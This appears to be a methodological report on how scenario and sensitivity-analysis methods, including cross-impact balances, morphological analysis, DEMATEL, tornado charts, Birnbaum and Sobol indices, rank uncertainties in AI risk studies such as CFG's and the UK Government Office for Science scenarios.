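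Succession traces where the other six scenarios lead. It replaces each failing state with the highest-scoring state for that variable, then repeats the test until the scenario stops changing or returns to an earlier one. The usual rule changes all the failing variables at once. In "intense, high, yes", the agreement calms the race while the intense race lowers investment and destroys the agreement, which gives "calm, low, no". In the next step, the lack of an agreement makes the race intense again while the calm race restores investment and the agreement, which gives "intense, high, yes" again. Four of the eight scenarios end in this cycle, and two end at each consistent scenario, counting that scenario itself.

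The cycle disappears if only one variable changes at a time. Suppose there is an agreement but racing is intense. If racing changes first, it eases and the agreement survives. If the agreement changes first, it collapses and the race continues. The matrix doesn't specify which would change first.

Weimer-Jehle describes four succession rules and shows that they all lead to the same consistent scenarios. However, the rules can produce different cycles and different "weights" (the number of scenarios that end at each destination). Zhao (2023), in *An approach to extend Cross-Impact Balance method in multiple timespans*, treats the rules as types of policy, from radical change in every area to milder change that addresses one problem at a time. This makes the choice of rule easier to explain, but an analyst still has to justify it.

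### What fixing a state reveals

An analyst can rank the three variables by fixing each one in turn, ignoring the fixed variable's own balance, and finding the consistent states of the other two. To compare this ranking with one based on harm, suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 20% with low safety investment and 2% with high investment, regardless of racing and agreement.

| Fixed state | Consistent states of the other two | Chance of catastrophe |
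|---|---|---|
| Racing intense | Low investment, no agreement | 20% |
| Racing calm | High investment, agreement | 2% |
| Agreement no | Intense racing, low investment | 20% |
| Agreement yes | Calm racing, high investment | 2% |
| Investment low | Intense racing without an agreement, or calm racing with one | 20% |
| Investment high | Intense racing without an agreement, or calm racing with one | 2% |

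Fixing either racing or agreement selects a single scenario. Fixing investment leaves the other two variables open, so investment ranks last. Yet investment changes the risk by 18 percentage points, as much as either of the others, and racing and agreement affect the risk only through investment. If a law kept investment high, racing would still decide whether there was an agreement, but the chance of catastrophe would be 2% either way.

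Fixing each variable in turn and rerunning the calculation therefore ranks the variables by how much they affect the scenario. Ranking them by their effect on harm requires a separate estimate of how likely harm is in each scenario. Adding catastrophe to the matrix as a fourth variable would not help, because the consistency test selects the state with the most support. If the scores reflected the probabilities, the test would select "no catastrophe" whether the risk was 2% or 20%.

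Salo and colleagues raise the related objection that the consistency test can discard nearly every scenario. In one of Weimer-Jehle's examples, only 3 of 324 scenarios pass, and Salo and colleagues construct matrices in which none do. A risk estimate that leaves out scenarios will be too low unless the analyst compensates for them. Analysts can add dangerous scenarios by hand, but the method has no theory for judging whether they have added enough. This is a serious limitation for AI risk, since a catastrophe only has to happen once and could happen while the world is moving from one stable scenario to another.

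### A model with four million scenarios

The Cascade Institute has used cross-impact balances to study the "polycrisis", its term for the many crises that now happen at once and worsen one another. *Polycrisis Core Model* (Homer-Dixon, Lawrence and colleagues, 2025) describes a model with 11 variables, including energy, health, inequality and world order, and 45 states in total. AI is not a separate variable, but information technology can have a limited, managed or unmanaged rollout. The team scored more than 1,800 influences between states for 2040.

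Eleven of the 4.05 million possible scenarios were consistent, and human wellbeing deteriorated in ten of them. The exception, called the Hope attractor, combined strong democracy, low violence, a managed rollout of information technology and breakthroughs in energy and food. About 0.3% of the possible scenarios (11,118) led to it.

That number has since risen sharply. *Polycrisis Core Model, v3.0* (Homer-Dixon, 2026) reports 51,733, and *Pathways to the Hope Attractor* (Homer-Dixon, 2026) reports about 67,000, with ten consistent scenarios instead of 11. Version 3.0 introduced a succession rule that changes only the most inconsistent variable at each step and forbids impossible jumps. The team must have changed some scores too, because the scores supporting the Hope scenario now total 85 instead of 81, and succession rules do not affect that total. We therefore cannot tell how much of the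 rise came from the new rule.

Neither a scenario's stability nor its weight measures its probability. Weight counts every starting combination equally, including those that nobody expects. Homer-Dixon and colleagues nevertheless describe the consistent scenarios as the world's most probable futures because they are stable.

The model may be more useful for finding which states have to change together. Homer-Dixon's team searched for the scenario closest to the present from which succession leads to the Hope attractor. In version 3.0, that scenario was four steps away, two in the material variables and two in the social ones. The count treats these steps as equal, although one could be far harder than another.

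In this model, a score of 3 means high confidence that one state promotes another, whereas Weimer-Jehle uses larger numbers for stronger influences. Adding these scores lets several weak but near-certain influences outweigh a strong one that the experts doubt. A zero can mean no influence, opposing influences that cancel, or too much uncertainty to judge, so the links that experts understand least may drop out of the calculation, even though they could be the most important to investigate.

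### How much rests on a single score

In the racing example, adding one influence can make a stable scenario unstable. Suppose low safety investment alarms governments and pushes them towards an agreement. If experts score this influence at 1, both original scenarios remain consistent. At 2, "agreement" and "no agreement" tie in the scenario with intense racing, so that scenario is only just consistent. At 3, "agreement" scores higher, so a difference of one point leaves only the calm scenario.

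Such ties are common in the Cascade Institute's model. Nine of the 11 consistent scenarios in the 2025 version had a margin of zero, so changing a suitable score by one point could make any one of them inconsistent. These ties do limited damage because the nine scenarios form four groups, and the scenarios within each group differ in only one variable, such as the amount of global warming. Breaking a tie might just select one member of a group. The Hope attractor had the largest margin, two points.

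Homer-Dixon and colleagues argue that errors in the scores should generally be unbiased and tend to cancel out. But errors that come from a shared worldview would not cancel, and the team acknowledges that its members' values and perceptions influence their judgement. The team plans to publish the matrix so that others can enter their own scores.

The team has also asked Anthropic's language model Claude to produce a matrix. Homer-Dixon reports in *Pathways to the Hope Attractor* that 40% of Claude's scores matched the team's exactly and 86% were within one point. Claude's matrix had six stable scenarios, five of them bad and one nearly identical to the Hope attractor. The hopeful scenario survived many changes to the scores, which is some evidence that it doesn't depend on just a few of them. But Claude was hardly independent of the team, which had first taught it the model's structure and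 mathematics. It had probably also learned from much of the same research that the team used.

### Panels played by a language model

Ross and Ross (2026), in *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*, replaced human experts altogether with Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview, which played five specialists discussing Germany's energy transition to 2050. They told the specialists to argue, record dissent and then reach a consensus. The simulated panel settled on 15 variables with three states each, and gave every influence a score and a confidence level from 1 to 5.

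Ross and Ross then simulated 10,000 paths, drawing new scores around the agreed ones for each path. The basic standard deviation was 0.2 for scores with the highest confidence and 1.5 for those with the lowest, and it grew by half between 2025 and 2050. They instructed a second simulated panel, of ten stakeholders, to choose one path and to prefer those that reached net-zero emissions by 2050.

This approach can produce a set of scenarios in days instead of months, and readers can check the reasoning behind each score in the transcripts, which run to more than 250,000 words. But Ross and Ross do not compare the scores with those of human experts, so the scores' accuracy is untested. Because one model plays all five characters, they have the same training and may make the same mistakes. The model also produces the confidence levels, so if it is overconfident, the simulated paths will vary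 too little.

Ross (2026), in *From transient shocks to unexpected outcomes*, used this matrix to test several kinds of disturbance, with 500 runs for each set-up: one strong shock in 2030, altered matrices with different levels of shock, uncertain scores combined with shocks, and random shocks alone. The agreed scores strongly favour net zero, and in most set-ups none or almost none of the runs ended in high emissions. With uncertain scores, however, 14 of 500 runs (2.8%) ended in high emissions.

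That percentage depends heavily on Ross's assumptions. The standard deviation of the scores grew to six times its initial size by 2050. For the least certain scores, it would reach 9 on a scale six points wide, so most draws would land at one end or the other. Ross calls many of the settings conventional or illustrative, and did not run a full sensitivity analysis.

In the runs with a strong shock in 2030, an average of 43% of the five-year periods ended in an inconsistent scenario. An analyst who studied only consistent scenarios would miss these. The figure is partly a result of Ross's limit of seven changes of state per period, which often stopped the system before it settled. Ross warns against treating these paths as forecasts of how a real system adjusts, and describes the method as "structured expert judgement stepped through time".

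Redrawing the scores could still help to rank uncertainties. An analyst could generate thousands of plausible matrices, fix each variable in turn within each matrix, and count how often each variable affects the scenario most. If one variable nearly always came first, its rank would not depend on a single guessed score, though it might depend on which variables and links the analyst included.

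## Which uncertainties AI scenario studies have picked

Researchers who write scenarios about advanced AI start with dozens of open questions and have to cut them down to a handful. Some have asked experts to rate possible developments. Others have removed variables that affect outcomes mainly through another variable, or kept the questions they judged both important and unresolved. The same question can rank first under one of these methods and be dropped under another.

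Several of these researchers used general morphological analysis, a method for problems with many variables that are hard to measure. The analyst lists the variables, gives each one a few possible states, and forms every combination that contains one state of each variable. The analyst then looks for pairs of states that cannot occur together and discards every combination that contains such a pair. Checking pairs takes much less work than checking whole combinations. Twenty variables with two states each produce more than a million combinations but only 760 pairs, and each rejected pair rules out a quarter of the combinations.

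This method can show which states are compatible, but not which variable has the largest effect on an outcome. Analysts also have to choose their variables first, so they have to justify that choice some other way.

### Ratings of impact and likelihood

Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2022), in *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence*, divided the future of AI into 14 dimensions, including timelines, race dynamics and international governance, each with three or four possible conditions. For race dynamics, these were cooperation, isolation, monopolisation and an arms race. The paper gives a total of 47 conditions, but its results table lists 46, which also matches its figure of 15,116,544 combinations.

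Kilian and colleagues looked for respondents in AI companies, universities, government, risk research organisations and online forums about alignment. They received 79 surveys on how likely each condition was and 42 on how each would affect society and security if it happened. They suggest that fewer people completed the impact survey because it required more speculation. The ratings reflect opinion in 2022, and some now look wrong.

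The team then built a network by linking conditions whose ratings had a correlation above 0.6, where 1 means they rise and fall together perfectly. Most conditions fell into two clusters, one with slower progress and widely distributed AI, and the other with rapid progress controlled by a few. Four conditions connected the clusters and scored high on betweenness centrality, which measures how often a condition lies on the shortest route between two others. The table compares these four with the three conditions rated highest for impact.

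| Condition | Impact | Likelihood | Connects the clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast takeoff (from human-level AI to far beyond it within days or less) | 0.88 | 0.45 | No |
| Arms race between countries | 0.86 | 0.67 | No |
| Influence-seeking by AI systems | 0.84 | 0.65 | No |
| Goal alignment remains unsolved | 0.70 | 0.74 | Yes |
| Failures are the dominant risk | 0.68 | 0.74 | Yes |
| Human-level AI in 20 to 40 years | 0.59 | 0.66 | Yes |
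| Mesa-optimisation (a trained system pursues a goal of its own) | 0.56 | 0.57 | Yes |

None of the four connectors was among the 14 conditions with an impact rating above 0.70. Mesa-optimisation tied for 22nd out of 46 on impact. An analyst who picked the conditions most central to the network would therefore have chosen a different set from one who picked those with the highest impact ratings.

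The connectors rank higher if likelihood counts as well. Multiplying the two ratings puts goal alignment fourth and failures fifth, although the timeline condition comes 11th and mesa-optimisation 21st. Respondents rated every condition separately, so the likelihood ratings are not ordinary probabilities. The ratings for human-level AI in under 20 years, in 20 to 40 years and in more than 40 years add up to 151%.

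Respondents seem to have given high impact ratings to conditions that would do harm, rather than to any condition that would make a big difference. International cooperation scored only 0.13 and the strongest form of corporate safety governance only 0.12, although either might prevent a catastrophe. The gap between the ratings of the best and worst conditions within a dimension is therefore a better guide to how much that dimension matters. The gap is widest for race dynamics (0.73), followed by the speed of takeoff (0.68) and corporate governance (0.67).

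Three of the four connectors belong to the two dimensions with the narrowest gaps, the main technical safety problem (0.28) and the dominant type of risk (0.13). Their gaps are narrow partly because the survey offered only dangers as conditions, with no option in which developers solved the problem. The technical dimension might have ranked near the top if the survey had included "alignment works" as a condition.

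### Why correlated ratings are not causal links

Suppose half the respondents worry about AI in general and half do not. The worried half rate the impact of an arms race at 0.9 and of mesa-optimisation at 0.8, while the others rate them at 0.5 and 0.4. The ratings for the two conditions have a correlation of 1, so the network links the conditions even if every respondent believes that neither affects the other.

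The network can also miss a link that every respondent believes in. If all the respondents are certain that an arms race would make developers neglect safety, they might all rate both conditions 0.8, and a correlation cannot be calculated when the ratings don't vary. Even when a correlation does reflect a belief about cause and effect, it cannot show which condition the respondents regard as the cause.

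This may explain why a timeline connected the two clusters. "In 20 to 40 years" was the middle answer, so people who expected slow progress and people who expected fast progress could both find it fairly plausible. Kilian and colleagues attribute its position partly to how strongly respondents believed in it. The finding is therefore about opinion, and gives no reason to think that a 20-to-40-year timeline would cause anything in particular.

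Other researchers have nevertheless classed this work as cross-impact analysis. Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, reviewed techniques from finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories that developers of advanced AI could adopt. They "encouraged" cross-impact analysis because it can combine many people's views and account for interactions between events. This was their weakest endorsement; they "strongly recommended" risk taxonomies, risk matrices and the Delphi technique, a structured way of collecting expert forecasts. They cite a 2023 paper by Kilian and colleagues on the global AI landscape as an application of cross-impact analysis to AI. Their description of it matches the 2022 study, and the paper appears to be that study's journal version, so the two should count as one piece of evidence.

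In the 2022 study, however, nobody estimated cross-impacts. The team told respondents to rate each condition independently, and later combined conditions by averaging their ratings. Human-level AI had a likelihood of 51% and a competitive takeoff 55%, so the team gave the pair a likelihood of 53%. But the likelihood of both happening cannot exceed 51%, the likelihood of the less likely one. It could be anywhere from 6% to 51%, depending on how the two are related, which respondents would have estimated in a cross-impact question.

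### What has happened to the timelines

The survey asked when AI would be able to do most of the cognitive tasks a human can do. Respondents gave "under 20 years" a likelihood of 42%, and the middle answer, 20 to 40 years, 66%. These answers overlapped, because "under 20 years" was defined as before 2040 and the middle answer as 2035 to 2070, so someone who expected 2037 could have rated both highly.

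Expectations have since moved much closer to the present. In two of the five scenarios that the Government Office for Science published in June 2026, AI matches most humans at most cognitive tasks by 2030. In another, it outperforms experts at virtually all of them. The office says human-level AI could arrive well after 2030 if developers need a fundamentally new approach, but it treats arrival within about eight years of the survey as a normal planning assumption. It cites measurements by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, showing that the length of software task leading systems complete about half the time rose from roughly 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026.

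In a similar survey today, a timeline other than "20 to 40 years" would probably bridge the fast and slow clusters, because the middle of the range of opinion has moved.

### Removing what lies upstream

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) developed its scenarios between August 2024 and April 2025. It first looked for parameters that could change major decisions, such as where companies invest billions or what governments agree with one another. It reports finding 25, although its published lists contain 22. It then tested them for causal independence, removing "upstream" parameters that act mainly by changing another parameter and "downstream" parameters that mainly follow from others.

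Nine core parameters remained:

- agents that can do economically useful work
- AI that speeds up AI research at least threefold
- effective guardrails against misuse
- alignment methods that still work when humans can no longer check the system's answers
- a US lead over China of less than a year
- a single developer at least a year ahead of its competitors
- powerful open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify
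- an escalating strategic rivalry between the United States and China
- a binding international agreement to restrict development

The ten upstream parameters that CFG removed include chip supply, a Chinese move against Taiwan, public backlash and information security at AI companies. The three downstream ones are job loss, rapid uptake of AI and the ability to undermine nuclear deterrence.

CFG explains each of these decisions, and its explanations can serve as a rough influence matrix. The next table counts the direct effects CFG mentions between parameters on its lists, though another reader might count a few differently.

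| Parameter | CFG's decision | Acts on | Acted on by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disruption of chip supply through Taiwan | Removed (upstream) | 3 | 1 |
| Outcome of the 2024 US election | Removed (upstream) | 2 | 0 |
| Information security at AI companies | Removed (upstream) | 2 | 0 |
| End of chip shortages | Removed (upstream) | 1 | 1 |
| US–China rivalry | Kept | 2 | 5 |
| Job loss | Removed (downstream) | 0 | 1 |
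| Rapid uptake of AI | Removed (downstream) | 0 | 4 |

A ranking by influence would put Taiwan first. The election and information security would tie for second with the rivalry, which depends on far more of the other parameters. All three removed parameters would be "determinant" variables in MICMAC, the kind its developers consider most crucial. In this count, the end of chip shortages directly affects only the automation of AI research. But automation affects rivalry and jobs, so a method that follows indirect paths would also count those as effects of ending the shortages. Multiplying influence by dependence would give a very different order, with rivalry scoring 10, Taiwan 3 and the election 0.

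CFG's rule makes sense for writing scenarios. If chip supply matters mainly because it helps or hinders automated research, a scenario that already specifies whether research is automated hardly needs a separate entry on chips. The rule is less suitable for deciding where to intervene. A government can restrict chip exports and a company can protect its models from theft, but nobody can directly end a rivalry between two superpowers.

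One of the parameters CFG removed is a discontinuous takeoff, in which a developer goes from automating half of its AI research to superintelligence in less than a month. This is close to the fast takeoff that had the highest impact rating in 2022. CFG removed it because it "mostly leads to a higher chance of misalignment", a judgement about its place in the causal chain. But a cause of misalignment could be one of the most important things to study for anyone worried about losing control of AI.

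### How the filter shapes the scenarios

The nine core parameters each have two states, which gives 512 combinations. CFG discarded those it found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant and grouped the rest into about ten storylines. It then revised the storylines with the help of 20 outside experts.

Some of its rules show that the nine parameters are not independent. CFG considered an AI arms race unrealistic without automated AI research, and thought unsolved alignment mattered less without it. If an analyst applied both rules strictly, all 256 combinations with automated research would remain, but only 64 of the 256 without it. Four out of five remaining combinations would then include automated research, regardless of how likely it is. A reader could easily mistake that share for a forecast.

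CFG also left out futures in which powerful open-weight models exist without large-scale misuse, "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse is more relevant to policy and CFG wanted a manageable number of scenarios. This choice is reasonable for stress-testing a policy. But because CFG chose to pair open-weight models with misuse, the scenarios are not evidence that one causes the other.

### Which of these questions events have answered

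The 2024 US election was over before CFG finished its work. Rapid uptake, which CFG defined as more than a billion weekly AI users, has almost certainly happened. The Government Office for Science reports that ChatGPT alone had about 800 million weekly users in October 2025.

CFG counted agents as useful if they could reliably complete common office tasks with more than five steps. Agents now complete software projects far longer than that, so the remaining disagreement is mostly about how reliable they are and how well they do other kinds of work. The US lead over China is also narrow for now. According to the office, open-weight models match the best closed models about three months later, and Chinese companies lead in open-weight systems. Unlike the result of the 2024 election, the US lead could change again.

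Nobody yet knows whether alignment methods will keep working on systems that people cannot supervise, or whether countries will reach a binding international agreement. The election result still affects export controls and relations with China, but it is already known, so forecasters don't need to predict it.

### Important and uncertain

The UK scenarios used the simpler rule of picking factors that were both important and highly uncertain. For the first edition, *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024), the Government Office for Science (GO-Science) held workshops and consulted more than 70 experts. It grouped 27 smaller uncertainties into five: capability; ownership, access and constraints; safety; level and distribution of use; and geopolitical context.

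The office defined two extreme outcomes for each of the five uncertainties, which gave 32 combinations. Morphological analysis cut these to a shortlist of 13, and experts voted for the five scenarios they found sufficiently diverse and interesting. This is a good way to choose stories for a workshop, but it does not measure which uncertainty has the greatest effect, because two scenarios can differ in interesting ways and still be about equally dangerous.

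The office also listed drivers it considered more certain. It expected leading models to keep improving, a few companies to stay at or near the frontier, AI to make existing harms worse, and more services to incorporate machine learning. These drivers formed the background to all five scenarios.

For the 2026 update, the Government Office for Science reviewed the original five uncertainties and decided that they still covered the main questions. It made labour displacement a sixth, and rewrote the evidence for all of them. An annex describes how each uncertainty relates to the others. Counting the direct effects described there gives this picture:

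| Uncertainty | Acts on | Acted on by |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | 5 | 1 |
| Security | 3 | 3 |
| Global cooperation | 3 | 2 |
| Distribution and model access | 2 | 1 |
| Adoption | 1 | 4 |
| Labour displacement | 0 | 3 |

Capability affects all the other uncertainties, including labour displacement, which affects none. Capability's lead is partly due to how the list is now divided, because the first edition had only four other uncertainties for it to affect.

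The count also doesn't show how unsure the office is about the direction of many effects. Higher capability could lead nations to start an arms race or to cooperate. Open-weight models are harder to monitor and people can strip out their safeguards, but outside researchers can test them more easily. A cross-impact matrix would need a positive or negative sign for each of these effects, and the evidence in the annex would often support either.

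Security is the uncertainty closest to loss of control, because the office uses that heading for alignment and control as well as malicious use. The office's scenarios suggest that security can get much worse without a change in capability, the most connected uncertainty. Slow Burn and Open Frontier both have the lowest capability score, 1 out of 5. Security scores 4 in Slow Burn, where defences mostly keep up with attacks, but only 2 in Open Frontier, where open-weight models have nearly caught up with closed ones and attackers generally have the advantage. These scores are the scenario writers' judgements, and the writers changed other things between the two scenarios too.

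The UK's Department of Health and Social Care went further and stopped treating capability, the variable with the most links, as an uncertainty. When it adapted the scenarios to its own work, it assumed that AI would be highly capable and used only the three scenarios with advanced AI. It asked how the health and care system would deploy, govern and benefit from AI. The exercise therefore cannot show whether the department's plans would still make sense if progress slowed.

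The office can also easily revise its scores, as it did between the two editions. The most dangerous scenario in the first edition had a safety score of 4. Its successor in the update, Take-Off, has a score of 1, because the office merged it with another scenario and wanted to make the danger from misaligned systems clearer. Comparing scenarios to estimate the importance of safety would therefore give different answers in the two editions, and much of the difference would come from editing.

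### An influence matrix for generative AI

Jonnala, Thomas and Mishra (2025), in *Navigating ethical minefields*, used "grey" DEMATEL to study the risks of generative AI. Their panel had 15 developers, 15 professionals who use AI at work, and 15 policymakers and regulators. Each participant received a spreadsheet with 14 risks and judged how strongly each one influenced every other, making 182 judgements on a six-point scale from "no influence" to "very high influence". Grey DEMATEL allows for the vagueness of these verbal answers by turning each one into a range of numbers before calculating a score.

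Toxic output, such as hate speech, had the highest direct and total influence in the developers' matrix. Toxic output and improper usage also ranked high among users and policymakers. Users' top three also included poor explanations of the AI's output. The strongest link in the study was from toxic output to improper usage.

Participants may have given this link a high score because they had already seen it presented as an example of influence. The spreadsheet included worked examples to explain the scoring, and one of them was how toxic outputs amplify improper usage. The study had no comparison group that received a different example, so we can't tell whether participants would have given the link the same score anyway.

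The policymakers' results have a labelling problem too. The paper lists "regulatory non-compliance", coded RE10, among their three most pressing risks, but Jonnala and colleagues' list of definitions gives RE10 as copyright infringement. A policymaker who scored copyright infringement was not necessarily judging regulatory compliance in general.

The researchers also measured how far apart the three groups were on each risk. Users and policymakers were less than 0.1 apart on every risk, while developers were mostly about 0.3 to 0.8 away from either group. Developers differed most from the others on biased training data, biased output and prompts designed to manipulate the AI. Averaging across all 45 people would have hidden these differences and perhaps produced a ranking that no group held.

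Jonnala and colleagues acknowledge that their sample was small and geographically concentrated, and that they did not simulate how one risk would set off another. Their results concern the everyday harms of generative AI. The list did not include an arms race, takeoff or loss of control, so participants could not choose them.

### Agreement and shared starting lists

The selections look like this side by side:

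| Study | Selection rule | What it picked |
|---|---|---|
| Kilian and colleagues, by network position | Ratings that correlate with both clusters | Failures, goal alignment, mesa-optimisation, a 20-to-40-year timeline |
| Kilian and colleagues, by rating | Highest average impact | Fast takeoff, arms race, influence-seeking |
| CFG | Relevance to decisions, then causal independence | Useful agents, automated AI research, guardrails, alignment, narrow US lead, clear front-runner, open-weight models, US–China rivalry, international agreement |
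| Government Office for Science | Important and highly uncertain | Capability, distribution and access, security, adoption, labour displacement, global cooperation |
| Jonnala and colleagues | Influence on other risks | Toxic output, improper usage |

Alignment or control appears in every row except the study of generative AI, and rivalry or cooperation between states appears in all of those rows but the first. This overlap may not mean that several independent teams have found the same pivotal uncertainties.

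The teams were not very independent, however. CFG read the first UK scenarios while its own project was under way, and took them as support for its use of morphological analysis. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Hamish Hobbs, two researchers who study AI risk, advised CFG and also advised the UK team on its 2026 update. Both teams relied on some of the same sources, including METR, the research group Epoch AI and the International AI Safety Report. The UK update started from the office's earlier list. The 2022 survey took many of its conditions, including fast takeoff and mesa-optimisation, from existing literature on AI risk that later scenario writers also knew.

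Broad headings also make agreement easier. The UK office's "capability" covers eight smaller questions, from computing power to robotics, and its "security" covers four. Almost any worry about AI would fit under one of the six headings. The studies agree much less about specific questions. CFG removed fast takeoff, which had the highest impact rating in the survey. CFG also removed job loss because it follows from other developments, while the UK office promoted labour displacement to a separate uncertainty. They probably treat job loss differently because their studies have different purposes. A department planning for unemployment needs to know how many jobs will disappear, whether or not job losses affect anything else in the model.

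The shared list may still be right. Researchers may keep returning to alignment and racing because both could decide whether people lose control of AI, and experts who read the same evidence can agree for good reasons. But their agreement is better evidence that these questions belong on the list than that they belong at the top, and it is no evidence against a question that none of the teams considered.

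In a fairer test, people from different fields would write down their own uncertainties before seeing anyone else's. The organisers could then merge these into one list, give different groups different worked examples, and ask everyone how much resolving each uncertainty would change the probability of a particular outcome by a particular date. If racing still ranked first among people who had never read an AI scenario, it would be much harder to attribute that ranking to respondents having read the same work.

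## How sensitivity analysis ranks the inputs of a risk model

Once analysts have written a risk as a formula, they can calculate how much each uncertainty changes the result instead of asking experts to judge it. Sensitivity analysis offers many measures for this. Straub, Betz and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity measures for engineering and environmental decision support*, point out that each measure defines an important factor differently, and that analysts often use whichever measure is traditional in their field.

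In an invented model, people lose control of AI only if someone deploys a system capable of taking control, the system is misaligned enough to try, and containment fails. An analyst puts the first condition at 80%, the second at 40% given the first, and the third at 25% given the other two. Multiplying them gives a risk of 8%. The analyst is unsure of all three figures and thinks the first could be anywhere from 70% to 90%, the second from 10% to 70%, and the third from 20% to 30%.

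### Changing one input at a time

The simplest method moves one input from its low value to its high value while every other input stays at its best estimate:

barᵢ = f(high value of i, best estimates of the rest) − f(low value of i, best estimates of the rest)

Varying one input at a time shows how far off the result could be if only that estimate is wrong. A tornado chart displays these ranges as horizontal bars. YHEC's *Tornado diagram* (2016), a glossary entry for health economists, explains that the widest bar usually goes at the top, which gives the chart its funnel shape. In the example, misalignment comes first because varying it moves the risk between 2% and 14%. Varying containment moves the risk between 6.4% and 9.6%, and varying deployment moves it between 7% and 9%.

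The chart doesn't show what happens when several estimates are wrong together. The risk is 1.4% if all three premises are at their low values and 18.9% if all three are at their high values, and both figures lie outside the longest bar.

This problem gets worse as the number of inputs grows. If the possible combinations of three inputs form a cube, one-at-a-time changes from the centre never leave the sphere that just fits inside it, which fills about half the cube. With ten inputs, the equivalent sphere fills less than 0.25% of the space, and the method leaves the rest unexplored, according to *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False*. The same paper reviewed 280 highly cited articles and found that 42% of the sensitivity analyses changed one input at a time. This method is adequate for a linear model, in which an input has the same effect whatever the values of the others,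 but fewer than one in ten of the models were clearly linear.

Changing one input at a time can miss an interaction completely. Suppose a catastrophe requires both a race between developers and low safety investment, and the analyst starts from a world with neither. Adding a race alone changes nothing, and neither does cutting investment alone. Both inputs therefore appear to have no effect, although the two changes together cause the catastrophe. Tarantola, Ferretti and colleagues (2024), in *An annotated timeline of sensitivity analysis*, report that such local methods still dominate in practically every discipline. These methods are appealing because when only one input has changed, any change in the result must come from that input.

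### From impossible to certain

The Birnbaum measure comes from reliability engineering, where analysts want to know which part of a machine matters most to whether it works. It compares the probability of the outcome when an event is certain with the probability when the event is impossible:

Iᵢ = P(outcome | event i certain) − P(outcome | event i impossible)

Huseby and Dahl's University of Oslo course *STK3405* defines Birnbaum importance as the probability that a component is critical, meaning that the states of the other components leave the result to depend on this one. In the three-premise model, the risk is zero if any premise is impossible, so a premise's importance equals the risk when that premise is certain: 10% for deployment, 20% for misalignment and 32% for failed containment. Failed containment therefore ranks first, although its bar in the tornado chart was barely a quarter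 as long as misalignment's.

The rankings differ because the Birnbaum measure does not depend on how unsure the analyst is. It also does not depend on how likely the event is, so racing scores 20 points in the earlier example no matter how likely a race is.

A purely structural version needs no probabilities. For each event, the analyst lists every combination of states that the other events could take and calculates the share in which that event decides the outcome. Suppose a catastrophe requires a dangerous AI system and at least one of three routes to causing damage. For any one of these four events, the other three have eight possible combinations of states. The dangerous system is decisive in seven of them, all except the one in which every route is closed. Each route is decisive in only one, when the system exists and the other two routes are closed. The structural scores are therefore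 7/8 for the system and 1/8 for each route. Of these measures, this one comes closest to ranking a variable by its position in a diagram, but that position is relative to one specified outcome.

Accounting for how uncertain each event is can reverse a Birnbaum ranking. *Component Importance Based on Dependence Measures* (2016) compares the Birnbaum measure with the covariance between an event and the outcome, which equals the Birnbaum measure times p(1 − p), where p is the event's probability. The two measures tended to give opposite orders in a system that works when any two of its three parts work. For example, suppose a defence collapses if any two of three safeguards fail, and their chances of failing are 5%, 10% and 20%. The most reliable safeguard ranks first by the Birnbaum measure (0.26, against 0.23 and 0.14 for the other two) but last by covariance (about 0.012, against 0.021 and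 0.022).

### Dividing up the variance

Sobol indices, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol, let all the inputs vary together and then divide the variance of the output among them. The first-order index is

Sᵢ = Var(E[Y | Xᵢ]) / Var(Y)

Here E[Y | Xᵢ] is the average output when input i has a known value. The index gives the share of the output variance that an analyst could expect to remove by learning that value, so it helps in deciding what to research first. The underlying idea dates to 1905, when Karl Pearson proposed the correlation ratio.

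Suppose that the premises in the three-premise model vary independently and that every value within a range is equally likely. The variance of each premise is then the squared width of its range divided by 12, which for misalignment is 0.6²/12 = 0.03. If misalignment is fixed at m, the average risk is 0.8 × 0.25 × m = 0.2m, which has a variance of 0.04 × 0.03 = 0.0012 as m varies. The total variance of the risk is about 0.00134, so the first-order index for misalignment is 0.0012/0.00134, or about 89%.

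The total index adds all the interactions in which an input takes part:

Sᵀᵢ = E[Var(Y | all inputs except Xᵢ)] / Var(Y)

An input's total index is the share of the output's variance that would remain, on average, if the analyst knew every other input. If the inputs are independent and an input's total index is close to zero, the analyst can fix that input at any reasonable value.

| Premise | Tornado bar (points) | Birnbaum (points) | First-order Sobol | Total Sobol |
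|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment | 2 | 10 | 2.5% | 3.0% |
| Misalignment | 12 | 20 | 89.5% | 91.1% |
| Failed containment | 3.2 | 32 | 6.4% | 7.6% |

Interactions account for less than 2% of the variance here. They matter much more in the model where a catastrophe requires both a race and low investment. If the two are independent and each has a 50% chance, each has a first-order index of one third. The remaining third of the variance comes from their interaction, so each has a total index of two thirds, whereas both inputs scored zero on the tornado chart.

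Decision-makers don't always care about variance. Straub and colleagues show that ranking inputs by first-order index gives the same order as ranking them by information value when the loss from a wrong estimate grows with the square of the error. The two rankings may differ for other kinds of loss.

### Ranking the premises in a chain

The three-premise model is a case of a more general form that writers on AI risk often use, in which the risk is a product of n premises:

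P = p₁p₂…pₙ

Differentiating with respect to one premise removes it from the product, which leaves

∂P/∂pᵢ = P/pᵢ

This is also the premise's Birnbaum measure. P is the same for every premise, so the least likely premise (the one with the smallest pᵢ) has the largest derivative and always ranks first.

That ranking depends on measuring changes in percentage points. One point is a larger proportion of 25% than of 80%, so it has a larger effect on the product. If the analyst instead halves each premise in turn, they all rank equally, because each change halves P. The least likely premise is therefore the best target for a policy that could remove ten points from any premise, but no better than the others for a policy that could halve any of them.

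To see which premise contributes most to the uncertainty, take logarithms, which turn the product into a sum:

ln P = ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ

If the analyst's uncertainties about the premises are independent, the variances also add up:

Var(ln P) = Var(ln p₁) + Var(ln p₂) + … + Var(ln pₙ)

The premise with the widest spread on a log scale therefore contributes the most. Spread on this scale depends on the ratio between the highest and lowest values. A premise that could be between 1% and 10% spans a factor of ten, while one that could be between 30% and 90% spans a factor of three, even though its range is more than six times as wide in percentage points.

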